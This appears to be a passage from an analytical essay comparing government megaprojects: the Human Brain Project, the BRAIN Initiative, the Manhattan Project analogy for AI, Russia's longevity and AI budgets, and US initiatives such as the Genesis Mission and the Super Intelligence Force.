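In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each to receive up to €1 billion over ten years. The Commission had held a competition for large projects because it thought Europe spread its research money too thinly, not because of a foreign threat. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, won with a plan to simulate the human brain on supercomputers. In 2009 he had told a conference audience that this was possible within ten years. His plan came closer than anything else governments have funded to the brain copy in Itskov's Avatar C.

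The announced €1 billion included money the Commission hoped to get from member states and other partners. Over the project's life, the EU paid €406 million of a total cost of about €607 million. Its share averaged about €40 million a year, roughly 0.03% of the EU budget.

Many neuroscientists thought the goal was premature. Biologists had mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 but still could not fully simulate its behaviour when the project began, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Markram replied that building a simulation would help to organise scattered data and show what was missing. His critics answered that nobody knew which details of a neuron mattered, so a larger simulation would mostly add more guesswork.

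The dispute became public in July 2014, after the leadership had dropped research on cognition from the project's core. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and several hundred others added their names. They objected to its narrow scientific aims and to a few people controlling money that they also received. An independent mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. In 2015 the project dissolved its three-man executive, which included Markram, and turned towards shared databases and computing tools.

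The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain, but it had produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a research platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers.

The American BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013, avoided that kind of failure by promising less. It grew out of a 2012 proposal by George Church, the geneticist who criticised Itskov's plan, and several colleagues to record the activity of every neuron in a brain circuit. They and the private Kavli Foundation interested White House science officials, and Obama compared the project with the mapping of the human genome. An expert panel then scaled back the project's aims. Its 2014 plan gave priority to tools for recording and influencing brain cells, and recommended spending $4.5 billion over 12 years.

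The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of the BRAIN Initiative, spread the money among competing laboratories. The initiative could therefore survive the failure of any single laboratory, whereas the Human Brain Project depended on one scientist's theory. The grants have paid for better electrodes, catalogues of brain cell types and maps of neural wiring. But because the initiative has no endpoint, it is hard to tell when it has succeeded, and it is easy for Congress to cut. The initiative's annual budget reached $680 million in 2023, about 0.01% of federal spending, and Congress reduced it to about $400 million the next year.

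### What the successes share

People usually credit the successes to a fixed physical goal, a feared rival, settled science and a single customer. Evidence from the eight programmes supports some of these explanations.

| Programme | Fixed physical goal | Feared rival | Settled science | One customer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A bomb | Germany | Mostly | US Army | Achieved |
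| Apollo | A Moon landing | Soviet Union | Yes | NASA | Achieved |
| Soviet bomb | A bomb | United States | Yes, after 1945 | The state, under Beria | Achieved |
| OGAS | No | United States | Partly | No, many ministries | Never built |
| Fifth Generation | No | IBM | No | No, the open market | Prototypes with few buyers |
| Strategic Computing | Three military systems | Japan, Soviet Union | No | No, three services | Useful parts, no machine intelligence |
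| Human Brain Project | No | None | No | No | Atlas and research platform |
| BRAIN Initiative | No | None | No | No | Tools and maps, still running |

Having a feared rival does not distinguish the programmes that succeeded from those that failed. Glushkov's rival was ARPANET, MITI's was IBM, and DARPA's were Japan and the Soviet Union. Rivalry helped these programmes win attention or money, but it could not supply missing knowledge. Settled science and a single customer better distinguish the successes. An army that needs a bomb can quickly tell whether it has one, whereas MITI built a fast logic machine and then found that nobody wanted it.

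Another possible explanation is money. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at least 1% of federal spending in their peak years, around a hundred times the share that Strategic Computing received. More money would have let DARPA back several methods at once, as the army did with uranium, and might have kept neural networks going. But American energy research after the 1970s oil shocks suggests that money alone is not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo on the same accounting, though its peak share of federal spending was only 0.5%. Observers generally regard it as less successful than Apollo. New energy technology had to compete with cheap oil for millions of private buyers.

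The table mostly lists programmes that people remember, which biases any lesson towards the features of famous successes. Wartime Germany had a fixed goal, a frightening enemy and some of the same physics as the Manhattan Project, but its army gave up on a bomb in 1942. The Soviet Union also tried to land a man on the Moon, but rival design bureaus fought over the programme, and its N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet government denied for almost two decades that it had been racing. So a programme can fail even with a fixed goal, a rival, established physics and a state customer.

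Agencies have reasons not to discuss their failures. Roland and Shiman estimate that DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts, and they write that its directors never mention Strategic Computing when listing the agency's achievements for Congress. DARPA commissioned their history, but a new office director withdrew support, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies.

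The Congressional Research Service lists bills from 2007 and 2008 that proposed a New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence and a New Apollo Energy Act. The sponsors drew on the prestige of programmes that had the government as their single customer, although energy technology has no such customer.

### Is the Manhattan Project a good model for AI?

Officials now use the comparison for AI, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. She examines three parts of the comparison that she thinks have had too little scrutiny: who controls the technology, how to keep it safe, and the Manhattan Project itself.

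She finds some value in the comparison on control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually contribute to harm on a similar scale. People have objected to giving one person so much responsibility in both cases. But a president who launches a missile chooses the target, whereas a company releases a general-purpose model to the public, and the damage comes later, when some users turn it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A policy copied from nuclear weapons would therefore tend to focus on the decision to release a model and neglect what users do with it. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats, but a race against an enemy gives officials a reason to hurry.

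Other critics mostly stress the difference in ownership. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies started the AI race. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the decisive difference is political economy, since borrowing and the hope of enormous private profits now drive the work. He repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might, so a government that wanted to pause would face a risk that Roosevelt did not.

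An advanced AI programme would also have a less definite goal. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that the AI race has no finish line, because developers can always build a more capable model. The Manhattan Project's leaders knew they had succeeded when they saw a test explosion in 1945, but "advanced AI" has no equivalent test. An agency could therefore neither prove that it had finished nor easily explain why it should stop.

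Supporters of the analogy can fairly reply that AI has changed since DARPA drew its pyramid. Since about 2020, developers have improved models fairly predictably by adding compute and data, so progress looks more like an engineering problem that a state could pay to speed up. That is a better argument for a large public programme than any available in 1983, though it applies to the next model and gives little reason to expect that a state could reach a final goal the same way. The bomb also required more than a crash programme. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were the value of talent and steady research funding, and that China has applied them to AI while America risks forgetting them.

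The comparison with the atomic bomb project works best for the motives of the people doing the work. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why physicists built a weapon they thought might destroy humanity. He found their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give today, and concluded that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it. The events of 1945 lend this some support, because the project's leaders did not stop when Germany, the enemy they had feared, surrendered.

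## Did Russia's rulers turn their interest into money?

Itskov's letters to Putin led to a panel discussion but, as far as anyone has reported, no money. The Russian government later set up its own programmes in life extension and AI, two of the fields that interested the people who met in Moscow in 2012. Both have lines in the federal budget, which makes it possible to compare what Putin and his ministers promised with what they allotted and, for life extension, what they paid out.

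### A national project against ageing

On 14 February 2024 Putin announced a national project called New Health Preservation Technologies. National projects are the government's main way of funding its priorities, and each has several sub-projects and targets for 2030. In May the deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova said this one would pay for technology to stop cells ageing, neurotechnology and other ways of helping people live longer. The government forecast it would save 175,000 lives by 2030.

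Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?*, an investigation with Radio Free Europe's Russian unit, traced the idea to Mikhail Kovalchuk. He is a physicist, a long-time friend of Putin and the head of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre. A source close to the Kremlin called him "obsessed with immortality" and said he had brought the subject to the president. Two other sources named him as the likely lobbyist. Kovalchuk oversees the state's genetics programme, which employs Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist whom Russian media identify as Putin's eldest daughter. He has told the upper house of parliament that the United States had created a subspecies of human with "limited self-awareness".

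Meduza relies on anonymous sources, and the Russian authorities have outlawed it, so it has little reason to favour them. But other reporting is consistent with its account. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, The Wall Street Journal named Kovalchuk and Vorontsova as the people leading the state's longevity research.

In June 2024 the Health Ministry wrote to research institutes demanding proposals in four areas:

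- drugs and devices against the effects of ageing cells, such as the loss of muscle and bone
- neurotechnology for failing memory and senses
- ways to correct the ageing immune system
- medical uses of bioprinting, which builds tissue from living cells layer by layer

A doctor at a national research centre told Meduza that specialists normally meet and argue for some time before a programme of this kind starts. This time the ministry wanted answers almost immediately. The experts Meduza interviewed took the letter to mean "just give us something".

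In earlier programmes, scientists approached the leaders first. Szilard and Einstein went to Roosevelt with a physical mechanism and a reason to hurry, and Flyorov did much the same with Stalin. In the longevity project, the president announced the goal, and officials then asked scientists what they could contribute. Kovalchuk is a scientist, but he does not specialise in ageing.

### Gene therapy, printed organs and pigs

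The News' *Inside Putin's $26bn quest for longevity* (2026), which republished the Wall Street Journal's report, describes three main lines of work. The newest is a gene therapy to slow the ageing of cells. Gene therapies deliver genetic material into a patient's cells to change how they work. The deputy science minister, Denis Sekirinsky, called the therapy "one of the most promising avenues in the fight against ageing" in April 2026. Doctors use gene therapies for some inherited diseases caused by a single faulty gene, but ageing has many causes, and no regulator has approved a gene therapy for it.

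The second line is bioprinting, where Russia has achieved real results. A private laboratory called 3D Bioprinting Solutions built the country's first bioprinter in 2014. In 2018, with help from the Russian space agency, it became the first to print human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland in orbit. In December 2023, surgeons at a Moscow military hospital used the laboratory's method to print skin directly onto a patient's wound. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, hopes to print complex human organs by 2030.

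Printing a human liver or kidney is much harder. Cartilage needs little blood, and a mouse's thyroid is tiny, but cells deep inside a large organ die unless a dense network of vessels feeds them. Nobody has yet printed a working organ of that size. State spending on bioprinting and related technologies rose from 1.2 million roubles in 2017 to 57 million in 2022, which was still less than $1 million.

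The third line is growing organs for transplant in mini-pigs, on a similar timetable. This is the most realistic of the three, since American surgeons have been transplanting organs from genetically edited pigs into patients since 2022. The organs in the earliest patients lasted only weeks or months, however. A patient with new organs would also still have an ageing brain, the same problem that Fight Aging! raised about Itskov's Avatar B.

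Putin seems to have had this work in mind on 3 September 2025, when a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up his conversation with Xi Jinping. Xi remarked that some people born this century might live to 150. Putin replied that biotechnology would let people "live younger and younger, and even achieve immortality", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality*. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that Reuters deleted its footage after Chinese state television withdrew the licence to use it. Fourteen years earlier, Itskov had publicly denied that Putin was personally interested in immortality. The recording is better evidence of elite interest than a speech would be, because neither man was talking for an audience, but it does not show how much Putin was spending.

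### Does Russia spend $26 billion on longevity?

The Wall Street Journal put the cost of Putin's longevity initiative at $26 billion, or about 2 trillion roubles, but gave no source or breakdown. The figure in Russia's budget is very different.

*Бюджет для граждан* (2024), the Finance Ministry's plain-language guide to the budget for 2025 to 2027, lists 5.7 billion roubles for New Health Preservation Technologies in each of the first two years and 6 billion in the third. The total is 17.4 billion roubles, or roughly $220 million. If the government kept paying 6 billion a year through 2030, the six-year total would be about 35 billion roubles, less than 2% of the reported sum. The money for 2025 was about 0.1% of the funding for all national projects and equal to less than four hours of Russia's defence budget for that year.

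Private money does not close the gap. Oblastnaya Gazeta (2025) reported that the national projects together would receive more than 40 trillion roubles from the federal budget by 2030 and at least 13 trillion from other investors, or about one private rouble for every three public ones. At that ratio, the longevity project would total about 47 billion roubles. To reach 2 trillion, investors would have to add more than 50 roubles for each one from the state.

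The $26 billion more likely comes from a mix-up with another national project with a similar name, Long and Active Life, which pays for ordinary medicine such as cancer treatment. The 2025 budget gave that project about 940 billion roubles over three years. The draft for 2027 raises its funding to 561 billion for that year alone, according to Vedomosti's *Минздрав оценил расходы на здравоохранение в 28,6 трлн рублей за три года* (2026). A six-year total would run into trillions. No published breakdown confirms that the $26 billion includes this project, but nothing else with a similar name is nearly big enough.

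Even the 5.7 billion is mostly for things other than ageing. The budget guide divides it among three sub-projects. About three quarters goes to developing new drugs, devices and medical "platforms", 0.9 billion a year goes to manufacturing medicines and devices already in demand, and most of the rest pays for managing medical research. The guide has no line for ageing. An official outline, *Национальный проект «Новые технологии сбережения здоровья»*, lists two more sub-projects, one of which, on regenerative medicine and "active longevity", aims to introduce five technologies against the ageing of cells and seven treatments made from living cells. Most of the outline's 2030 targets concern self-sufficiency. Russia is to make 90% of its essential medicines and 40% of its medical devices. According to NovaMedica (2024), it already made about 80% of those medicines in 2023.

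The money also moved slowly at first. By 1 April 2025 the government had paid out 3.8% of the project's funds for the year, against 22.9% for the national projects overall, according to TASS's *Expenditures on National Projects in Russia total $15.9 bln* (2025). By 1 December the figure was 82.4%, according to Business Online's *84.7% of the Planned Volume Expended on National Projects* (2025). The ministries eventually spent all the planned money, but by then the plan had shrunk. PharmEco's *Golikova*, a reprint of a trade journal's report, gives the year's spending as 4.84 billion roubles, about 15% less than the budget law had set. Spending began slowly in 2026 as well, reaching 9.8% of the annual sum by 1 April, according to GxP News' *Russia’s Federal budget provides 1.5 bln rouble boost for genetic research centres* (2026).

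When Golikova presented the first year's results, she said that 345 medicines and 992 medical devices had gone into production, and that 14 new drugs and 23 devices were in clinical trials. Her examples were a vaccine against birch pollen allergy, a cancer drug called EnteroMix, a non-opioid painkiller, and treatments for worn joints. Some of these mainly help old people, but none treats ageing itself.

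Some of the work is closer to the announced theme. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, reported that doctors from 50 regions had trained in "healthy longevity medicine" and would work on preventing disease in new longevity centres inside existing clinics. The national target behind this is an average life expectancy of 78 by 2030, a level that many countries passed years ago by ordinary means.

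Direct grants for research on ageing are smaller still. The Russian Science Foundation, the state's main body for competitive grants, supported seven projects on ageing from 2016 to 2020 and 43 from 2021 to 2025. The Moscow Times reports that those grants were worth at least 21 million roubles in the first period and 172 million in the second, or about €1.8 million by Novaya Gazeta Europe's count. Despite this eightfold rise, the second total equals only 0.4% of the foundation's budget for 2025 alone. Vorontsova leads one of the newer projects, under a scheme that pays up to 30 million roubles. If she received the maximum, her grant was about a sixth of the total for 2021 to 2025.

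| What the figure describes | Billion roubles | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Longevity initiative", as the Wall Street Journal reported it | about 2,000 | Unexplained |
| New Health Preservation Technologies, 2025 to 2027 | 17.4 | Budgeted |
| The same project in 2025 | 5.7 | Budgeted |
| The same project in 2025 | 4.84 | Spent |
| Science foundation grants on ageing, 2021 to 2025 | at least 0.17 | Awarded |

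The table omits the separate budgets of the Kurchatov Institute, Rosatom and the state's genetics programme, some of which certainly goes to work on ageing and organs. The true total is therefore higher than the national project's share, but it would have to be more than fifty times higher to justify the headline.

### Why the longevity money stayed small

A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that developing new medicines costs billions of roubles and that no national project could cover it, "especially right now". The war in Ukraine takes the money and has driven away people who might have used it. Alexander Ostrovsky, who founded 3D Bioprinting Solutions, sold his medical company Invitro in 2023 for between $200 million and $250 million and moved to Europe. He had valued Invitro at $1 billion two years earlier, and people who know him told Meduza that officials had pressured him to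 sell. Gero, a company that looks for drugs against ageing, cut its ties with Russia from 2018 and now works from Serbia.

Mikhail Batin, a businessman and former regional legislator who had campaigned in Russia for longer life for more than twenty years, emigrated to the United States after the invasion. "They can allocate the money, but who's going to create the technology?" he asked. Batin is hostile to the government he left, and his remark that no Russian could boast a paper on ageing in *Nature* may be exaggerated. But a source close to Gero's leadership said that before the war many of the most cited researchers in the field worked in Russia, which makes the loss of scientists look larger.

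Interest from Russia's leadership has led to heavy spending on a technology before. *PUSIN for Putin*, published by the independent Russian science publication T-invariant, recalls that some twenty years ago Kovalchuk secured about 180 billion roubles from Putin for nanotechnology by arguing that Russia could leap ahead of the West. This was over five times what the longevity project would receive by 2030, even before adjusting for inflation. Officials spent the money with mixed results, and it did not create a Russian nanotechnology industry. In terms of Goertzel's conjecture, the nanotechnology programme received heavy spending but failed to shift the technological balance, while the longevity project has not received heavy spending.

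Patronage and Putin's own health help explain why the project exists. A friend of his lobbied for it, his daughter holds a grant, and one hospital source called it "the whims of an aging Politburo". These motives explain the budget less well, because most of it is for developing or manufacturing drugs and devices in Russia, which a government under sanctions would want even if its president were young.

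### Brain implants

Neiry, a private company that builds brain implants, is the nearest thing in Russia to Itskov's plan for controlling machines by thought. Its partner is an AI institute at Moscow State University led by Katerina Tikhonova, another of Putin's daughters. T-invariant found that Neiry's investors include a state technology fund and funds linked to the billionaire Vladimir Potanin. The company says it has carried out more than 500 successful operations on animals and planned its first human trials for 2026. Between 2027 and 2030 it wants to implant a device that would let people operate gadgets by thought and adjust their own moods.

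Neiry's founder, Alexander Panov, talks about this much as Itskov did. He expects states to compete over who has the most "upgraded people", and he calls the result *homo superior*. But T-invariant found no peer-reviewed paper explaining how Neiry's implants work, and no scientist willing to assess its plans. In Neiry's best-known video, pigeons with implants turn left or right on command.

Panov mainly asks the government for looser rules. He wants it to name a few regions where surgeons could implant any device the patient agrees to, and he points out that this would cost the budget nothing. Meanwhile, he has been raising money from the public, with a minimum of about $2,000 per person. He may have judged correctly what he could get from the state.

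### AI in Putin's speeches and in strategy

In his most famous statement on AI, Putin told pupils and students on 1 September 2017 that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would become the ruler of the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly on it, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shared nuclear technology.

In October 2019 Putin approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. It mentioned "strong" AI, which could think and adapt like a person, but called this a complex scientific problem and focused mostly on ordinary uses in industry, medicine and government. A revised version in February 2024, after ChatGPT had raised expectations of AI, called for universities to produce at least 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, about five times as many as in 2022. It also called for the country's AI supercomputers to reach one exaflop,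 or a billion billion calculations a second. That would take between 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precise the calculations had to be. American companies were already building clusters of 100,000 in 2024.

In 2026 Putin also created a presidential commission on AI. Commissions and strategies cost little, but they show that the subject has reached the top of the government. The Singularity is also a respectable subject in Russian academia. In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* (2025), published in the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev argued that human-level AI will almost certainly arrive between 2027 and 2029 and begin an era of "technological singularity". Their forecast is no longer eccentric, but their reason for being so sure is weak. They note that the dates coincide with those of an "evolutionary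 singularity", the point at which a curve of accelerating historical change reaches infinity.

Such curves have misled people before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade after their paper.

The first of the four steps in Goertzel's conjecture has happened for AI, more fully than he could have known in 2012. Putin has also taken the second step, since his statement that AI leaders will rule the world plainly shows that he considers the technology a national interest.

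### The AI budget

The federal project called Artificial Intelligence had 9.15 billion roubles for 2026. The draft budget the government sent to parliament on 30 September would cut this to 8.66 billion for 2027, a little over $100 million, according to CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026). The money helps train elite AI students and supports what the government calls breakthrough research. Prime's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" заложили более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026) puts planned funding at 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029.

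In November the government proposed adding 5 billion roubles to the 2027 budget of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", an increase of almost 60%, according to Vedomosti's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026). That would raise 2027 funding to the level planned for 2029. The officials' priority is to get Russian AI models used across the economy. The increase is still a proposal, so it counts as announced money.

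The AI project is part of a larger national project on the "data economy", which mostly pays for running the state's own computer systems. Interfax's *Бюджет нацпроекта "Экономика данных" в 2027 г. может составить 147 млрд рублей* shows that hosting government systems in a state cloud would cost about 17 billion roubles in 2027, nearly twice the original AI budget. The table compares the draft figures with total federal spending of 48.8 trillion roubles.

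| Draft federal budget for 2027 | Billion roubles | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| National project on the data economy | 147.1 | 0.30% |
| Digital government, within that project | 85.4 | 0.17% |
| Cybersecurity infrastructure, within that project | 24.0 | 0.05% |
| AI, with the increase proposed in November | 13.6 | 0.03% |
| AI, as first drafted | 8.7 | 0.02% |
| Prototype quantum processors | 2.5 | 0.01% |

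Russia's AI project gets a share of the national budget comparable to what Europe gave the Human Brain Project, and far below the 1% that the United States gave the Manhattan Project in its peak year. Even with the increase, the AI project would get about 40 billion roubles over the three years of the budget. CNews reports that the government plans to give 99 billion roubles to Roskomnadzor, the agency that censors the Russian internet.

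These numbers understate what Russia spends on AI. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, is just over half state-owned and develops one of Russia's two best-known families of AI models. The government also pays half the cost of selected company projects to adopt Russian software, and it was considering raising its share to 80% for those that use AI. Kadukov (2026) reported in *В правительстве обсудят увеличение грантов для ИИ-проектов до 80%* that more than 200 projects had qualified since 2022. According to a Vedomosti headline, Putin has proposed partnerships with private investors for new data centres, which would also keep most of the cost out of the budget.

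Military AI is the biggest unknown. The defence budget for 2025 was 13 trillion roubles, and the government does not publish how much of that went to AI. Even 0.1% would be more than the budget of the whole civilian AI project. Russia has an obvious reason to pay for guidance software in drones, and its civilian drone programme had 32.7 billion roubles in 2025, almost six times as much as the longevity project. So Russia may well spend heavily on AI for the war, but openness to the Singularity would not be the reason.

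### Chips, people and borrowed models

More money would not give Russia the same access to advanced chips as other countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, stopped making processors designed by Russian firms, and Nvidia stopped selling there. Russia's own factories cannot replace these chips. The most advanced chips they make are of roughly the 90-nanometre generation, which leading manufacturers introduced in the early 2000s, while today's AI chips are of the 4-nanometre generation or newer.

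Traders in third countries still get some Nvidia servers into Russia, at a higher price and without the maker's support. Even at the ordinary price of around $30,000 a chip, the extra 5 billion roubles proposed for 2027 would buy about 2,000 chips, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity.

Russia also lost people. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of those working at the country's technology companies, had left and not come back. The clearest example is Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and was its strongest AI company. In 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local buyers for about $5 billion, far below market value because of Moscow's rules on foreign sellers. The parent renamed itself Nebius, kept a team of more than a thousand people and now builds data centres for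 AI in Europe and America. Other countries therefore now benefit from some of the capacity that Goertzel's conjecture needed.

Russian companies have made up part of the shortfall with foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yandex said it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Russian bank T-Bank also built models on Qwen, while Sberbank trained its own GigaChat models. Starting from someone else's model saves most of the compute, and nobody can switch off a model already on a Russian server. But a company that depends on Alibaba's releases will stay behind Alibaba and has no guarantee the next release will be free.

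Many Russians use foreign AI. At a Moscow AI conference on 26 November 2026, Putin complained about the "shadow" use of neural networks, including foreign ones, by employees and officials whose organisations had not adopted any. He said this put trade secrets and personal data at risk, but that bans could not stop it.

### "The situation has truly changed"

In the same speech, Putin returned to his 2017 remark. According to TASS, the state news agency, he said people once believed that the country leading in AI would become the "ruler of the world", but the situation had changed radically and now even having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and approving a national action plan.

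A sceptic would say that Putin is making the best of a bad position. In 2017 a Russian company could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, and it was at least imaginable that Russia would lead in AI. Nine years later that is no longer imaginable, so he has good reason to tell his country that the prize was never worth so much. The timing supports this reading, but the rest of the speech fits it less well, because he also said it would soon be "impossible to live without" these technologies and that changes in many industries might be revolutionary.

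He may instead have meant what he said about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. He asked companies to shift investment towards finished products and redesign their work around them, and he said AI could help Russia cope with its shortage of workers. The increase that officials proposed nine days earlier also gives priority to spreading Russian models. This is a sensible aim for a country that cannot lead, and economists elsewhere make similar arguments even for potential leaders. But factories and offices gain more from good models than from poor ones, and if Russian employees are already secretly choosing foreign tools, they presumably think the domestic ones are worse.

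The speech is best read as a warning about dependence on foreign technology. Putin said that foreigners could press a "button" and stop everything, or covertly use their software for their own ends, and that Russia had already been through something similar. He also said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users. He therefore wants Russia to keep building its own large models, even though he said that having the best one would not bring superiority. A country that fears being cut off can rely on a good enough model, provided it controls that model. The longevity project reflects the same priorities. Putin launched it to extend life, but it largely became a programme for developing and making medicines and devices in Russia.

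If this reading is right, it helps explain why Russia's AI budget is small and why the government raised it without changing its scale. A government that wants sovereign AI can stop spending once its models are adequate, whereas one that wants to lead has to keep up with its rivals' spending. The reading also fits Putin's older dislike of monopoly. In 2017 he promised to share the technology if Russia won the lead, and in 2026 he said that AI would become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". That view is convenient for a country in Russia's position, but he already held a version of it in 2017, when he still talked about ruling the world.

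The action plan and the strategy to 2036 should help show whether Putin still wants Russia near the front. Large sums for chips and data centres would mean that he does, and that he was playing down a race he intends to stay in. Spending on adoption grants and training courses instead would mean he has given up on leading.

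## Is the United States funding superintelligence as a state?

In 2012, people who took the Singularity seriously thought such ideas did not reach the top of the American government, and Randal Koene had found Russian officials more willing to discuss them. By October 2026, the American president had made "Super Intelligence" the government's official name for AI and had set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead. His administration had also announced more than $5 billion for a national programme for AI in science. Four American technology companies planned to spend almost 150 times that sum in 2026 alone.

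### A Manhattan Project on paper

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the commission meant systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that beats the best human at everything is closer to superintelligence than to the usual idea of AGI. The Washington Times (2024) summed up the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

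The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so that the companies could count on the money. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Despite the name, the commission did not propose a government laboratory like Los Alamos. Private companies would do the work and the state would be a guaranteed customer, much as the military was for early semiconductors.

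Critics objected that the report offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Congress has not created the programme.

### The Genesis Mission

A year later President Trump used the same comparison. His order of 24 November 2025, reproduced in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The programme itself is a shared computing platform for scientists, run by the Department of Energy.

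The department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and federal agencies hold enormous collections of scientific data. Genesis is meant to connect the two. Researchers train models on the data for a particular field, then use AI agents to propose hypotheses, run simulations and in some cases operate robotic laboratories. Los Alamos, for example, is leading a project on an autonomous system for establishing that nuclear fuel is safe to use in a reactor. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

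None of the published challenges is to build AGI. They include childhood cancer, the electricity grid and nuclear weapon components. Companies supply many of the AI models, so the state is using frontier models that it did not build. The Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from its partners, some of it as computing credits and access to models.

The legal basis for funding Genesis is also weak. A president can direct agencies, but only Congress can appropriate money for them. Trump's order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Genesis depends on what Congress has given the agencies or will give them later.

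In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, an essay for the website UnHerd, the economist Pippa Malmgren (2026) defends the comparison on different grounds. She sees Genesis as part of a struggle to take control of science away from a fallible establishment. One of her examples is Barry Marshall, who drank a broth of bacteria to show that they cause stomach ulcers after other scientists had ridiculed the idea. But Marshall's experiment cost little and his difficulty was getting colleagues to believe him, so the example supports changing who judges research proposals more than it supports building a national computing platform.

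### "It's not artificial"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his explanation that day: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." A week earlier he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

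In the order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, "Super Intelligence" for now covers whatever federal law already classes as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, such as a program that suggests films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition reflecting the abilities of today's systems. That period ended on 28 November, and the order requires only that he send the draft to the president.

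The new name is weak evidence that Trump expects a Singularity. The Hindustan Times saw it as a response to bad publicity, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Still, the order does claim that current systems "do much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, a claim no American president would have signed in 2012. Trump's words are some evidence of elite interest, though his reasons may have more to do with salesmanship.

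### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force's work is mostly review and coordination. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the main tasks in the Force's charter, which The Wall Street Journal saw. The Force must examine the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to respond better using agencies' existing powers. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the proper federal role, so the report is due around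 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

Trump gave the Force no laboratory, published budget or regulatory power. STL.News (2026) warned readers not to mistake it for a new intelligence agency, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in AI research. The Justice Department still adopted the label in November, when it created its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Such bodies, like Putin's commission on AI, cost governments little money.

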